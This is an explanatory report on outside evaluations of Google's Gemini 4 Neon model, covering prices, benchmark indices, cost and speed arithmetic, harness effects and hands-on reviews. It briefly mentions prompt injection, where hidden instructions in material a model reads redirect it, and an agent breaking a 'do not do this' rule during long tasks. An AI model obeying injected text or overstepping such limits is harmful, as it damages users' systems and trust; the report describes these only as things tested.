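# Independent evaluations of Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026

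## The release of Gemini 4 Neon and Google's faster pace

Gemini 4 Neon is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write, reason and operate other software. Google released it on 18 November 2026 as the middle model of its Gemini 4 family, between Hydrogen, which is faster and cheaper, and Carbon, which is for the hardest tasks, those that take many steps. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), presented the model as a cheaper way to get a leading model's ability in complex coding and analysis. Within eight days, outside testers had run their own evaluations, with differing results. Neon came third on one index, second on a reasoning test and sixth on a benchmark of very hard professional work.

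*‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Neon as available through the Gemini API (which lets developers' own programs call the model), Gemini for business, Google's coding platform Antigravity and the Gemini app. In the app, Neon replaced Argon, the first model of the family. All of these require payment. Antigravity and the app offer Neon to Pro and Ultra subscribers, and the API has no free tier for it, according to *Gemini 4 Neon*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. Google reserved a cybersecurity version, at least at first, for vetted defenders in its Fairwind programme.

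Neon takes in text, images, audio, video and PDF files and answers in text. Its context window, the amount of material it can work with at one time, is one million tokens, enough for half a dozen novels. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. TrustList found two maximum figures for the length of a single answer on Google's models page, 64,000 tokens and one million, with no explanation of the difference. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which cover Argon, contain a likely explanation. Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the developer's program has to request very long outputs in instalments. If Neon works the same way, 64,000 is probably the limit for one instalment.

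### Thinking levels, harnesses and the cost of a task

Neon writes out reasoning before it answers, and the user can control how much by setting the thinking level, which some testers call the effort level. The four levels are low, medium, high and xhigh, and the default is high. Argon had only the first three. Google introduced xhigh with Hydrogen, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A result listed as "Neon (xhigh)" therefore applies to the model at that setting. At another setting, its score can differ, and its cost and speed usually will.

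A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out jobs of many steps on their own. To do this, a model needs a harness, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. Google's harness is Antigravity CLI and Anthropic's is Claude Code. The choice of harness can affect scores a great deal. On the SWE-sweep benchmark, Google reported 12.8% for Neon in a harness called mini-SWE and 39.0% in Antigravity, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), a digest of the launch post. The two runs may have differed in other ways too. Still, a threefold gap is larger than most of the gaps between rival models that testers argue about, and it means that a score for Neon in Antigravity reflects both the model and the harness.

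Cost per task is the average price of completing one task of a benchmark. Leaving aside discounts for reused text, it comes from a short sum:

cost of a task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

where the prices are per million tokens. Input is what the model reads and output is what it writes. Google bills reasoning as output, and output costs five times as much as input across the Gemini 4 family. So a higher thinking level raises the bill even though the price list stays the same, and a model with cheap tokens can turn out expensive if it needs a lot of them.

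### Prices

The standard rates below come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Model | General release | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October 2026 | $4 ($2 until 30 November) | $20 ($10 until 30 November) |
| Carbon | 10 November 2026 | $4 ($2 until 30 November) | $20 ($10 until 30 November) |
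| Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Neon | 18 November 2026 | $3 | $15 |

Input that Google has cached from an earlier request costs 95% less, or $0.15 per million tokens for Neon. Customers pay half the standard rate if they can wait for their answers and 80% more if they want priority. Processing outside the global service costs 10% more.

The price increase for Carbon and Argon went ahead on schedule. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, reported on 1 December that both models now cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while Neon and Hydrogen prices did not change. In his example, a coding agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 in a single call. That call cost 9 cents on Carbon in November and 18 cents after the increase. On Neon it still cost 13.5 cents.

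The price comparison between the two models therefore reversed twelve days after Neon came out. Until 30 November, Neon's tokens cost 50% more than Carbon's, so Neon had to finish a job with a third fewer tokens to cost the same. Since then they have been 25% cheaper, so Neon can use up to a third more tokens without costing more. Almost all the outside evaluations date from the discount period, so any claim from that time that Neon is cheaper than Carbon depends on which Carbon price the tester used.

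Google's prices are moderate compared with other companies'. Faisal points out that Carbon's full price now exactly matches that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that Carbon costs half as much per token as Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5.2. Franzen also cautions that what matters to a buyer is how many tokens, retries and human corrections a finished job takes, which applies equally to Neon.

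### Four models in seven weeks

Artificial Analysis called Neon Google's "fourth model in just seven weeks". The count covers only the main Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), not Google's other releases in the same period, such as an image generator. The seven weeks run from 30 September, when Google announced Argon, to 18 November. Faisal, writing for a Pakistani site, dates the Argon announcement to 1 October, perhaps only because of the time zone.

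Google announced Argon before releasing it, however. According to Google Cloud's notes, the model became generally available, that is, open to customers without an invitation, on 13 October. Counting from that date, Google released the four models in 36 days. Carbon was also announced before its general release. Google unveiled it on 29 October but at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Everyone else willing to pay had to wait until 10 November, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Artificial Analysis's phrase is accurate on its own terms, but if anything it understates how close together the last releases were, since three of the four models became generally available within eight days.

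It is unclear how much of the faster release pace reflects faster progress. According to Faisal, Google built Carbon on top of Argon and tuned it for longer reasoning, so four releases don't necessarily mean four models trained from scratch. Some of the speed may come from Google splitting the results of one long effort into several products and releasing them one after another.

The contrast with the summer is still real. Google had promised a flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*, the model was still in testing in July, reportedly because it had fallen short on coding, and Google had no model in the public top ten. Google instead shipped Flash models, its fast and inexpensive line. It released three on 21 July, the same day it first mentioned Gemini 4, according to Constellation Research's *Google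 launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026).

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took questions about this on an earnings call the same week, which 9to5Google covered in *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). He conceded that Google needed to improve at coding, especially agentic coding, and said he wanted new Flash models almost monthly. He also said that the next generation of leading models would need much larger base models, and that Google was already training Gemini 4. 9to5Google guessed from past releases that Gemini 4 would launch in November or December, so Argon came at least a month earlier than expected. Gemini 3.5 Pro may never have been released, since the newest Pro model on Google Cloud's price list is 3.1 Pro, which is still marked as a preview.

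In early September Google had still not released its flagship, but it had released four Flash models in 106 days, by the count in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). If that count runs from the first release to the last, the average gap was 35 days. The gap between the Gemini 4 models was 16 days from Argon's announcement, or 12 from its general release. By November Google was therefore releasing models more than twice as fast as in the summer, and these models competed near the top.

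Its competitors were also releasing models quickly. Carbon entered Artificial Analysis's index in first place, but Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, had overtaken it by the time Carbon went on general sale the next day. Artificial Analysis published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. When Neon appeared a day later, the two models ranked above it on that index were both less than two weeks old, and the rankings could change by the end of the month.

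### What Google claimed at launch

Google's launch post mixed outside rankings with the company's own results. The outside rankings included third place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on the same firm's index for coding agents. The post also cited first place on an office automation test by the software company Zapier, and second place both on the Vals Index and for steerability in Agent Arena. Google chose which outside rankings to quote, but anyone can look them up.

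Google also listed scores on a number of named benchmarks, which appear to be its own runs. AiSeek's digest gives these:

| Benchmark | Score Google reported for Neon |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, at high | 65.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, at high | 46.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 70.5% |
| RiemannBench | 84.0% |
| HLE-Diamond | 71.3% |

Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026) reports that Neon beat Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on most of the tests in Google's comparisons. Those are reasonable rivals for a middle model, but Anthropic and OpenAI each have a stronger public model, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so Neon could still rank third overall.

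Google made headlines by claiming that Neon finishes tasks three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost, as Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) worded it. Speed here means the time to complete a task, which depends on both how much the model writes and how fast. Google also said that Neon costs 32% less per task than Carbon at the default high level. That is 68% of Carbon's cost, so the two figures presumably come from different tasks or settings.

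The price list gives a rough check on both. At standard rates, Neon's tokens cost 75% as much as Carbon's. Assuming the same mix of input and output, Neon would have to use about 9% fewer tokens to bring a task down to 68% of Carbon's cost, and 20% fewer to bring it down to 60%. Both reductions are plausible. Against Carbon's discounted launch-day price, Neon could reach 60% only by using less than half as many tokens, so Google was almost certainly using the standard price. If so, a developer who switched from Carbon to Neon in November because of the claim would have paid about 20 to 36% more per task until the discount ended. Artificial Analysis also used standard prices. It found that Neon saved less than Google's figures at xhigh and more at high.

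The remaining claims concern how Neon behaves, and outsiders are least able to check these. Google said that in its internal tests in Antigravity, Neon made things up less often than any of its previous models. It also said that Neon keeps Carbon's protections against severe misuse and against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It reported that Neon refused 1.98% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and none on Terminal-Bench Science. A refused task normally counts as a failure, so refusals at these rates would lower Neon's scores by at most two points. TrustList, which had verified none of the launch figures, left them all out of its entry.

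## Artificial Analysis's measurements on release day

Artificial Analysis published its measurements of Neon on release day. Neon scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index at the xhigh level, which put it third overall and one point ahead of Carbon. Neon also cost less per task than Carbon and finished much sooner. However, the one-point lead is too small to show that Neon is better, and the saving is based on a Carbon price that customers were not yet being charged.

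### How the Intelligence Index works

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmarks fall into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. The details below come from Artificial Analysis's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A benchmark is private if its questions or answers are unpublished.

| Benchmark | Category | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Private |
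|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | Produces reports, spreadsheets and other files for long business projects | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | Carries out office workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 132 | 15% | Yes |
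| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | Does software and system jobs by typing commands | 66 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | Carries out scientific research workflows by typing commands | 70 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Science | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | General | Answers factual questions, or declines to answer | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
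| HLE-Diamond | General | Answers very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Most of these tests are strict. On the two Terminal-Bench tests, a task counts only if the model's work passes every check, and a GDP.pdf answer has to meet all its listed criteria. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and one serious fault reduces an attempt's score to zero. On AutomationBench, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. The CritPt subset leaves out the 30 problems that seven leading models had already solved in all five attempts. Partly for these reasons, a score near 60 was enough for third place.

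Private tests make up 60% of the index. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and companies can tune their models to do well on them. Private questions are harder to prepare for, but they aren't completely secret, because Artificial Analysis has to send them to Google's servers to test a Google model, even if it keeps the answers private.

The index was in its fifth version when Neon came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 on 27 October, in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Version 5.0.1, which changed only the grading of CritPt, followed in November, but the firm's version history doesn't give the day. *Gemini 4 Neon Review*, a comparison by the cloud engineer Aleinikov (2026), gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at the October launch and 59 by 19 November. The new grading would explain the extra point, in which case version 5.0.1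 was probably in use when Neon came out, or within a day of it.

Scores from older versions of the index are no guide to Neon's standing, because the tests have become harder. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1, close to Neon's score (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1*). A later model, Fable 5.1, scored no more than 55 on version 5.0. The tests the firm has dropped include GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It had become saturated, meaning the best models scored so near the top that it no longer separated them.

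### Third place and the one-point lead

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their max setting, ranked first and second, followed by Neon (xhigh) at 61 and Carbon (high) at 60. Aleinikov's comparison also lists Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. This was fast progress for Google, whose Argon had scored 50 on version 5.0 three weeks earlier. However, most of the gain had already come with Carbon. Artificial Analysis called Neon's improvement over Carbon small, with modest gains in knowledge work, visual reasoning and coding.

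The firm published no margin of error with Neon's score, but the task counts allow a rough estimate. One CritPt problem is worth 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 index points, so four more physics problems would account for Neon's whole lead over Carbon. So would five more tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science. More generally, suppose that each benchmark's tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. Then the following limit holds:

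standard error of the index score ≤ √( sum of w² ÷ 4n )

w is a benchmark's weight in index points and n is its number of tasks. Excluding AA-Briefcase, whose ratings work differently, the limit is about 1.5 points. Nearly all of it comes from the four smallest science and coding tests, which have 40 to 132 tasks each and together make up half the index's weight.

Neon and Carbon attempted the same tasks, which cancels out some of this error when comparing them. Neon's one-point lead over Carbon could still easily be luck, and its two-point lead over Opus 5.5 is only slightly more secure. Neon ranks third in the table, but it is safer to treat Neon, Carbon and Opus 5.5 as roughly equal, below the two leaders.

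### Cost compared with Carbon

Artificial Analysis found that Neon cost $6.44 per task at xhigh, 17% less than Carbon's $7.76. It reported that Neon wrote about 15% more output tokens than Carbon and attributed the saving entirely to Neon's token prices, which are 25% below Carbon's standard prices.

Neon's cost was 6.44 ÷ 7.76 = 0.83 of Carbon's, slightly below the 1.15 × 0.75 = 0.86 expected from using 15% more tokens at 25% lower prices. The difference probably comes from input tokens, which the 0.86 estimate leaves out. According to Artificial Analysis's *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the firm counts new and cached input as well as reasoning and answers. It calculates an average cost for each benchmark, then weights these averages in the same way as the scores.

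The firm's speed figures can be used to separate the cost of output from the cost of input. Neon generated about 110 tokens per second for about 21 minutes per task, and Carbon about 57 tokens per second for about 36 minutes. Multiplying speed by time gives the number of output tokens, and the price list gives their cost. The rest of the total cost must be for input.

| Per task | Neon (xhigh) | Carbon (high), standard price |
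|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | about 139,000 | about 123,000 |
| Cost of output | $2.08 | $2.46 |
| Cost of input (the remainder) | $4.36 | $5.30 |
| Total cost | $6.44 | $7.76 |

On this estimate, about two thirds of each model's bill was for reading, which is plausible for agents. In six of the nine benchmarks, which carry 70% of the weight, the model works with tools over many steps and normally has to reread the record of its earlier steps at each one. The harness for the two Terminal-Bench tests, for example, never shortens that record. Neon's input cost 18% less than Carbon's at prices 25% lower, so Neon used roughly a tenth more input, by value. Its input therefore grew less than its output did, which is enough to explain why the saving was 17% rather than the predicted 14%. The estimate uses rounded numbers, and small differences in how the firm averages tokens and costs could also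 explain part of that gap.

In either case, Artificial Analysis was right about the source of the saving. Neon uses tokens less efficiently than Carbon, but Google charges less for each one. At Carbon's standard prices, Neon would have cost about $8.59 per task, 11% more than Carbon.

Carbon would have cost about $3.88 per task under its half-price introductory offer, which was still in force on 18 November. Neon therefore cost about 66% more and scored one index point higher. Artificial Analysis labelled its Carbon figure as non-discounted and gave the discounted token prices further down, and Constantin repeated the warning the next day. A reader who saw only the headline that Neon cost 17% less would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model to use that month. The 17% figure has been correct since the offer ended on 30 November.

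Neon scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 (max) and cost about a third less than the $10.04 per task measured for Opus in October. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (max) scored 55 at $1.27 per task, about a fifth of Neon's cost. The day before Neon's release, Artificial Analysis had found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models offered most of the best available combinations of score and cost. A buyer who can accept a few points less than the top score probably has better options than Neon at xhigh.

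### Time compared with Carbon

Neon wrote 15% more tokens than Carbon but wrote them almost twice as fast, so its time per task should be about 40% less (1.15 × 57 ÷ 110 = 0.60). This is roughly consistent with the times Artificial Analysis reported, which were about 21 minutes for Neon and about 36 for Carbon.

The close match is weak evidence that the result is accurate, because Artificial Analysis calculates the time in much the same way. Its figure covers only the time a model spends generating tokens and, according to a chart caption on one of its model pages, excludes the wait for the first token and other overhead. Someone using Neon as an agent also waits for commands to run and files to load. Those delays are much the same for either model, so the difference a user notices will often be smaller than 40%.

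Speed also varies with the service that delivers the model. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, Aleinikov saw about 127 tokens per second for Neon and 46 for Carbon. At these speeds, and with the same 15% difference in tokens, Neon would finish 2.4 times as fast as Carbon, compared with 1.7 times at Artificial Analysis's speeds. Both figures are below the threefold gain that Google advertised, although Google may have measured Neon at its default level, where it presumably writes less.

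### The Coding Agent Index

The firm has a separate ranking for programming, in which each entry is a model together with its harness. Artificial Analysis's *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* describes the score as an equal-weight average of three benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. Two of them, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, are also in the Intelligence Index, though the programming ranking uses a slightly newer release of Terminal-Bench. The third is a set of 124 technical questions about software from the data company Scale AI.

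| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon (xhigh) | Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |

Carbon (high) scored 55. Artificial Analysis put Neon three points ahead of it rather than four, which must be due to rounding. Aleinikov gives Neon's more exact score as 58.6, so its lead over each Claude model could be between about a tenth of a point and just over one point. Google was entitled to cite first place in its launch post, but Artificial Analysis described the three models as level.

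Neon did the work for 46% less than Opus 5.5 and 56% less than Fable 5.2. This is Neon's strongest result in the release-day data, since its score was equal and its cost much lower. The saving applies to developers who pay by the token. Many people instead use Antigravity or Claude Code through a monthly subscription, where the cost per task depends on the plan and its limits.

It is harder to tell how much of the coding score is due to the model. A harness provides the model with tools and instructions, and determines how much of the earlier work it sees and when a job ends. Neon ran in Google's harness, Antigravity, while the Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. If Antigravity is slightly better at these tasks, a slightly weaker model running in it could still come first.

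In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tried to measure this effect by running each model on the same 80 coding tasks in two harnesses, its maker's and a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. On average, the maker's harness gave no clear advantage. But with only 80 tasks, the results are compatible with Anthropic's harness being anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better, a range much wider than the gaps at the top of the Coding Agent Index.

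The average for Opus also combined two opposite results. In Anthropic's harness, the model did 9 points worse on tasks from software projects and almost 24 points better on programming contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. If the pattern is real, the mix of tasks in a benchmark can determine which harness looks better. Arjmandi also estimates that each task Opus solved cost 30% to 60% more in the neutral harness, but usage records are missing, so even the direction of that difference is uncertain.

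Neon may depend on its harness more than those two models did. Google's results on SWE-sweep differed threefold between mini-SWE and Antigravity, and Aleinikov also notes that Neon scores far lower in bare, text-only harnesses. The Intelligence Index avoids much of this problem because each of its agentic tests uses the same harness for every model. It is therefore the fairer comparison of the Neon and Claude models themselves, while the Coding Agent Index is closer to what developers will get when they install Antigravity or Claude Code.

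When a model refuses a coding task on safety grounds, the attempt may end, or another model may finish it. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as the fallback models. Some of the Claude scores may therefore include work by an older Claude model, which could have raised or lowered them slightly.

### Office work and factual reliability

AA-Briefcase is the firm's own test of office work, added to the index in September. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.2* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes projects that run for several weeks and involve thousands of source files, including emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and market research. For each task, the model works in a sealed environment without internet access, can take up to 500 steps, and submits finished documents.

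Other language models then grade the documents in two ways. They check each submission against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and they compare pairs of submissions, choosing the one with the better analysis and the one with the more professional presentation. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, share the comparisons, which limits the influence of any judge that favours its own company's style. The firm turns all these results into Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise comparisons. A higher rating means a greater chance of being preferred, and GPT-5.5 at medium effort is rated 1000.

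Neon (xhigh) scored 1700 overall and 1771 for presentation. Its presentation score was the highest of any model, 45 points above the previous leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max). On the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the presentation of Neon's documents to Sonnet's about 56% of the time, a modest advantage. Sonnet 5.5 led the test in October with an overall score of 1812, 112 points above Neon's. Neon's documents therefore look better than Sonnet's but score lower once the judges also consider the analysis and whether the work meets its requirements. The overall score matters more for most office work, because a well-designed report can still be wrong.

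The gap has only a small effect on the index. Artificial Analysis converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Neon's 1700 becomes 0.60 and adds 9 of the 15 available points. Sonnet's rating would add 9.8.

AA-Omniscience, which measures how reliable a model's facts are, contributes two figures to the index. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, counts for 10%. The hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counts for 5%. Lowering this rate by 20 percentage points adds one point to a model's index score, as much as Neon's lead over Carbon.

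The release-day article gives neither figure for Neon. This is unfortunate because Google had claimed that Neon makes things up less often than Google's earlier models. Both figures went into the score of 61, but a model can reach the same score by knowing more or by guessing less, so the score alone cannot show whether Google was right.

### Independence from Google

Artificial Analysis describes its work as independent, and its results carry more weight than Google's own for that reason, but the companies it ranks are also potential customers. In its highlights report for the end of 2025, it advertised subscriptions for AI labs and other businesses from $3,000 a quarter. The services included support for a company's AI launch, with performance figures, brand assets and independent validation. It is unclear whether Google is a customer or paid for anything connected with Neon.

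The firm also develops benchmarks with companies that have an interest in the results. In September, it launched a cybersecurity index with partners including NVIDIA and IBM (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index Alliance*). On 10 November, eight days before Neon's release, it helped Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launch the Multimodal Knowledge Agent evaluation (MKA), which Google DeepMind created to test office work on files with complex visual content.

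The firm then included MKA among the results in its Neon article. Neon scored 56%, two points more than Carbon and one less than Claude Fable 5.2. Google designed MKA, and a company that designs a test knows what it rewards and tends to build its models with the same abilities in mind, so this result is weaker evidence of Neon's ability than one from a neutral test would be. Any advantage was not enough to put Neon first, however, and it had no effect on Neon's Intelligence Index score of 61, because MKA is not one of the index's nine benchmarks.

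Google almost certainly gave Artificial Analysis access to Neon before the release, since the firm published results from a long series of tests on the first day and Google's launch post already included the score and the ranking. Early access gives readers outside measurements at once. But Google could also see the score before deciding whether to announce it, so the rankings in a launch post are likely to be the flattering ones.

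There is no sign that any of this biased the results in Google's favour, and the same article included findings that did not help Google's launch. It reported that Neon used more tokens than Carbon, that its saving came only from its price, and that its tokens cost 50% more than Carbon's on release day. Checking the numbers is a harder problem, because other testers can rerun only the four public benchmarks, which make up 40% of the index. They have to trust the firm for the remaining 60%, because keeping those tests secret stops companies from preparing for them but also stops outsiders from repeating them.

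## Theo's trial on real code and other hands-on tests

On 20 November, two days after Neon's release, the developer and video maker Theo Browne, known online as Theo, posted a 32-minute review of the model. He had used it nonstop on real projects in T3 Code, his own program for working with coding agents. Other people tried Neon on their own work in its first weeks. Such trials can expose problems that benchmarks miss, including crashes and unpredictable usage limits. But in most of them, one person tried only a few tasks and judged the results, so they are weak evidence of how Neon compares with similar models.

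### Theo's five jobs

In *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, the programmer Flavio Copes (2026) picks out five jobs from the review. One was to debug a slow virtual private server, a rented share of a computer in a data centre. Slowness can come from too little memory, a faulty program or many other causes, so a model has to run commands and rule out causes one at a time. The owner can then see whether the server got faster, although a restart can also help for a while without fixing the cause.

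Theo also had Neon set up another machine and hand the work over. This requires installing the right software and passing on enough information for the work to continue. A review posted two days after release is too early to catch mistakes that surface only weeks later, when someone needs a missing file or setting.

The bug diagnosis concerned T3 Code, which Theo develops, so he was unusually well placed to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounded right. The work on a project called TS-Rust aimed to make it smaller and faster. Both are easy to measure, but a program can also get smaller and faster by losing something it needs, so the measurements mean little unless it still passes its tests.

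In the remaining job, Neon had to obey an instruction not to do something. This matters because an agent with access to someone's computer can do damage quickly, and it has to follow the instruction at every step. A model that breaks such a rule at 2% of its steps would get through a 10-step job without a violation 82% of the time, but through a 100-step job only 13% of the time. A short demonstration can therefore make a model look more obedient than it is.

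These jobs show the variety in Theo's trial, but they don't produce an overall score. Copes considered the review alongside benchmark results and concluded that Neon was much stronger than one would expect from a model in the middle of Google's range. His account of the review also covers where Neon fell short.

Theo tested Neon in T3 Code, his own product, which he knows well enough to notice when a problem comes from the program rather than the model. However, Neon's results depend heavily on the harness, so his experience may not match that of someone using Antigravity. He also has an interest in T3 Code's success, and reviews of new models bring it attention.

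### His earlier reviews of Google's models

Theo has both praised and attacked Google's models. According to *Google won. (Gemini 2.5 Pro is INSANE)*, TwinMind's automatic summary of his 2025 video, he praised the model's reasoning and coding and said that contacts at Google had helped him get high usage limits for T3 Chat, his chatbot service. He therefore depends on Google as a supplier while reviewing its products.

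Theo's May 2026 review of Gemini 3.5 Flash was harsh. According to YouTube Summaries' *Google IO crash-out* (2026), he thought the model looked good on charts but failed at real agentic work. It was the only model that could not rewrite his game, Fish Slop, and its version had broken graphics and game mechanics that didn't work. The model also used about 72 million tokens on a set of benchmarks, compared with 22 million for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which in his view cancelled out its speed. He also criticized Antigravity CLI because scrolling typed characters into the input box and he had to log in again at every launch.

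According to YouTube Summaries, Theo argued in another video from before Neon's release that Gemini models are smart but behave poorly on long agentic tasks because Google lacks the right training data. He said Google has plenty of code but too few records of agents at work, and no good process for producing them. Server debugging and machine setup are closer to long agentic tasks than exam questions are, so they were sensible tests for Neon.

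The five jobs that Copes describes don't include the Fish Slop rewrite. Without a repeat of that task, the two reviews don't measure progress from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Neon. One complaint from May, about heavy token use, has a counterpart in Artificial Analysis's results for Neon.

Theo also has a reason to soften his criticism of Google, which owns YouTube. He said in May that YouTube had stopped an earlier critical video from earning money and flagged it for "enabling dishonest behaviour", a decision it later reversed. He published the May video anyway. Given that record, any praise he gave Neon deserves more weight than praise from someone who likes every new model.

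### Copes's comparison with Opus 5.5 and Carbon

Before writing about Theo's review, Copes ran his own small test. He gave Neon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Carbon two small coding tasks, a commit message (the note that describes a change to code) to rewrite, and a 100,000-token prompt to search. Neon got everything right. Tasks this easy aren't very useful for ranking leading models by ability, but they can still show large differences in cost.

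On the long search, Neon cost 42% less, almost certainly compared with Opus. Its input tokens were 25% cheaper than Opus's, so token price doesn't explain the whole saving. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and the rest of the saving would be explained if the same material came to about 29% more tokens with Opus. Carbon's tokens were cheaper than Neon's because its introductory discount still applied.

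The result reversed on a short program for reading CSV files. Neon used almost eight times as many reasoning tokens as Opus and cost three times as much. Its output tokens were 25% cheaper, so it must have produced about four times as many in total, counting both reasoning and code.

A short calculation shows how both results can be true. Using the list prices of $3 and $15 for Neon and $4 and $20 for Opus, and assuming that both count the same number of input tokens, Neon is cheaper when

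input tokens > 15 × Neon's output tokens − 20 × Opus's output tokens ... (all ÷ 1)

All three quantities are token counts for one prompt. For example, if Opus writes 1,000 tokens and Neon writes 4,000, Neon is cheaper only when the prompt is longer than 40,000 tokens. With a very short prompt, Neon costs three times as much as Opus, as it did on the CSV program.

Neon is therefore better value for work with a lot of reading, which includes most agentic coding. This fits Artificial Analysis's finding that Neon cost about a third less per task than Opus. Someone who mostly asks short questions could pay more for Neon despite its lower prices. The thinking level also affects the result, and Copes recommends the default high level over xhigh.

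### Reports from other users

The Chinese technology column *Epic CEO盛赞的Gemini Neon，普通开发者用着真的香吗？* (数码问答课, 2026) relays praise from two well-known programmers. One of them, David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, said that Neon had helped him halve the startup time of his Linux system, Omarchy, and cut its shutdown time by two thirds. Others can measure these times, so his report is better evidence than a general impression. But it doesn't show that Neon is better than its rivals, because another model might have achieved the same reductions.

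Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, used Neon to explore links between an unusual branch of set theory and the type systems of programming languages. He said Neon produced ideas faster than he could understand them, and that he had to study to keep up. He found that AI speeds up work on precisely defined problems, such as proving a theorem, more than on conceptual ones, such as finding a design that fits a vague intuition. His experience suggests that Neon can be useful to an expert, but a user who has trouble following a model's reasoning will also find it hard to spot its mistakes.

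The column also cites figures from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Developers used 100 trillion Neon tokens through the API in about two weeks, and Neon reached that total 50% faster than earlier models. This shows strong demand, but tokens are a poor measure of useful work because a model that reasons at length uses more of them for the same task.

Other users were less happy, mainly with Antigravity. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Neon是好车，奈何Antigravity跑不起来* (2026) (roughly, "Neon is a good car, but Antigravity can't get it moving") gathered early reactions for the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Users liked Neon's speed and its visual work, such as recreating a web page's animations, though some found its finished products bland. They complained that Antigravity froze, that the model was sometimes unavailable and that they could spend hours on simple changes without making progress.

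Two of these complaints concern limits that a buyer would not expect from Neon's specifications. The model's context window holds a million tokens, but users reported that Antigravity could lose track of early material after about 128,000. Antigravity also applies five-hour and weekly quotas at the same time, and users found it hard to predict how much of either a complex job would use.

The article includes two tests of Antigravity, which may have used earlier models. In one, Antigravity built the email program with the most features, but it didn't connect the program to a real Gmail account and crashed twice. In the other, a code review, 5.2% of its warnings were false alarms, and it found 70.7% of the defects, weighted by importance. Both figures were lower than those for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The low false alarm rate is not clearly an advantage, because a cautious reviewer raises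 fewer false alarms partly by reporting less.

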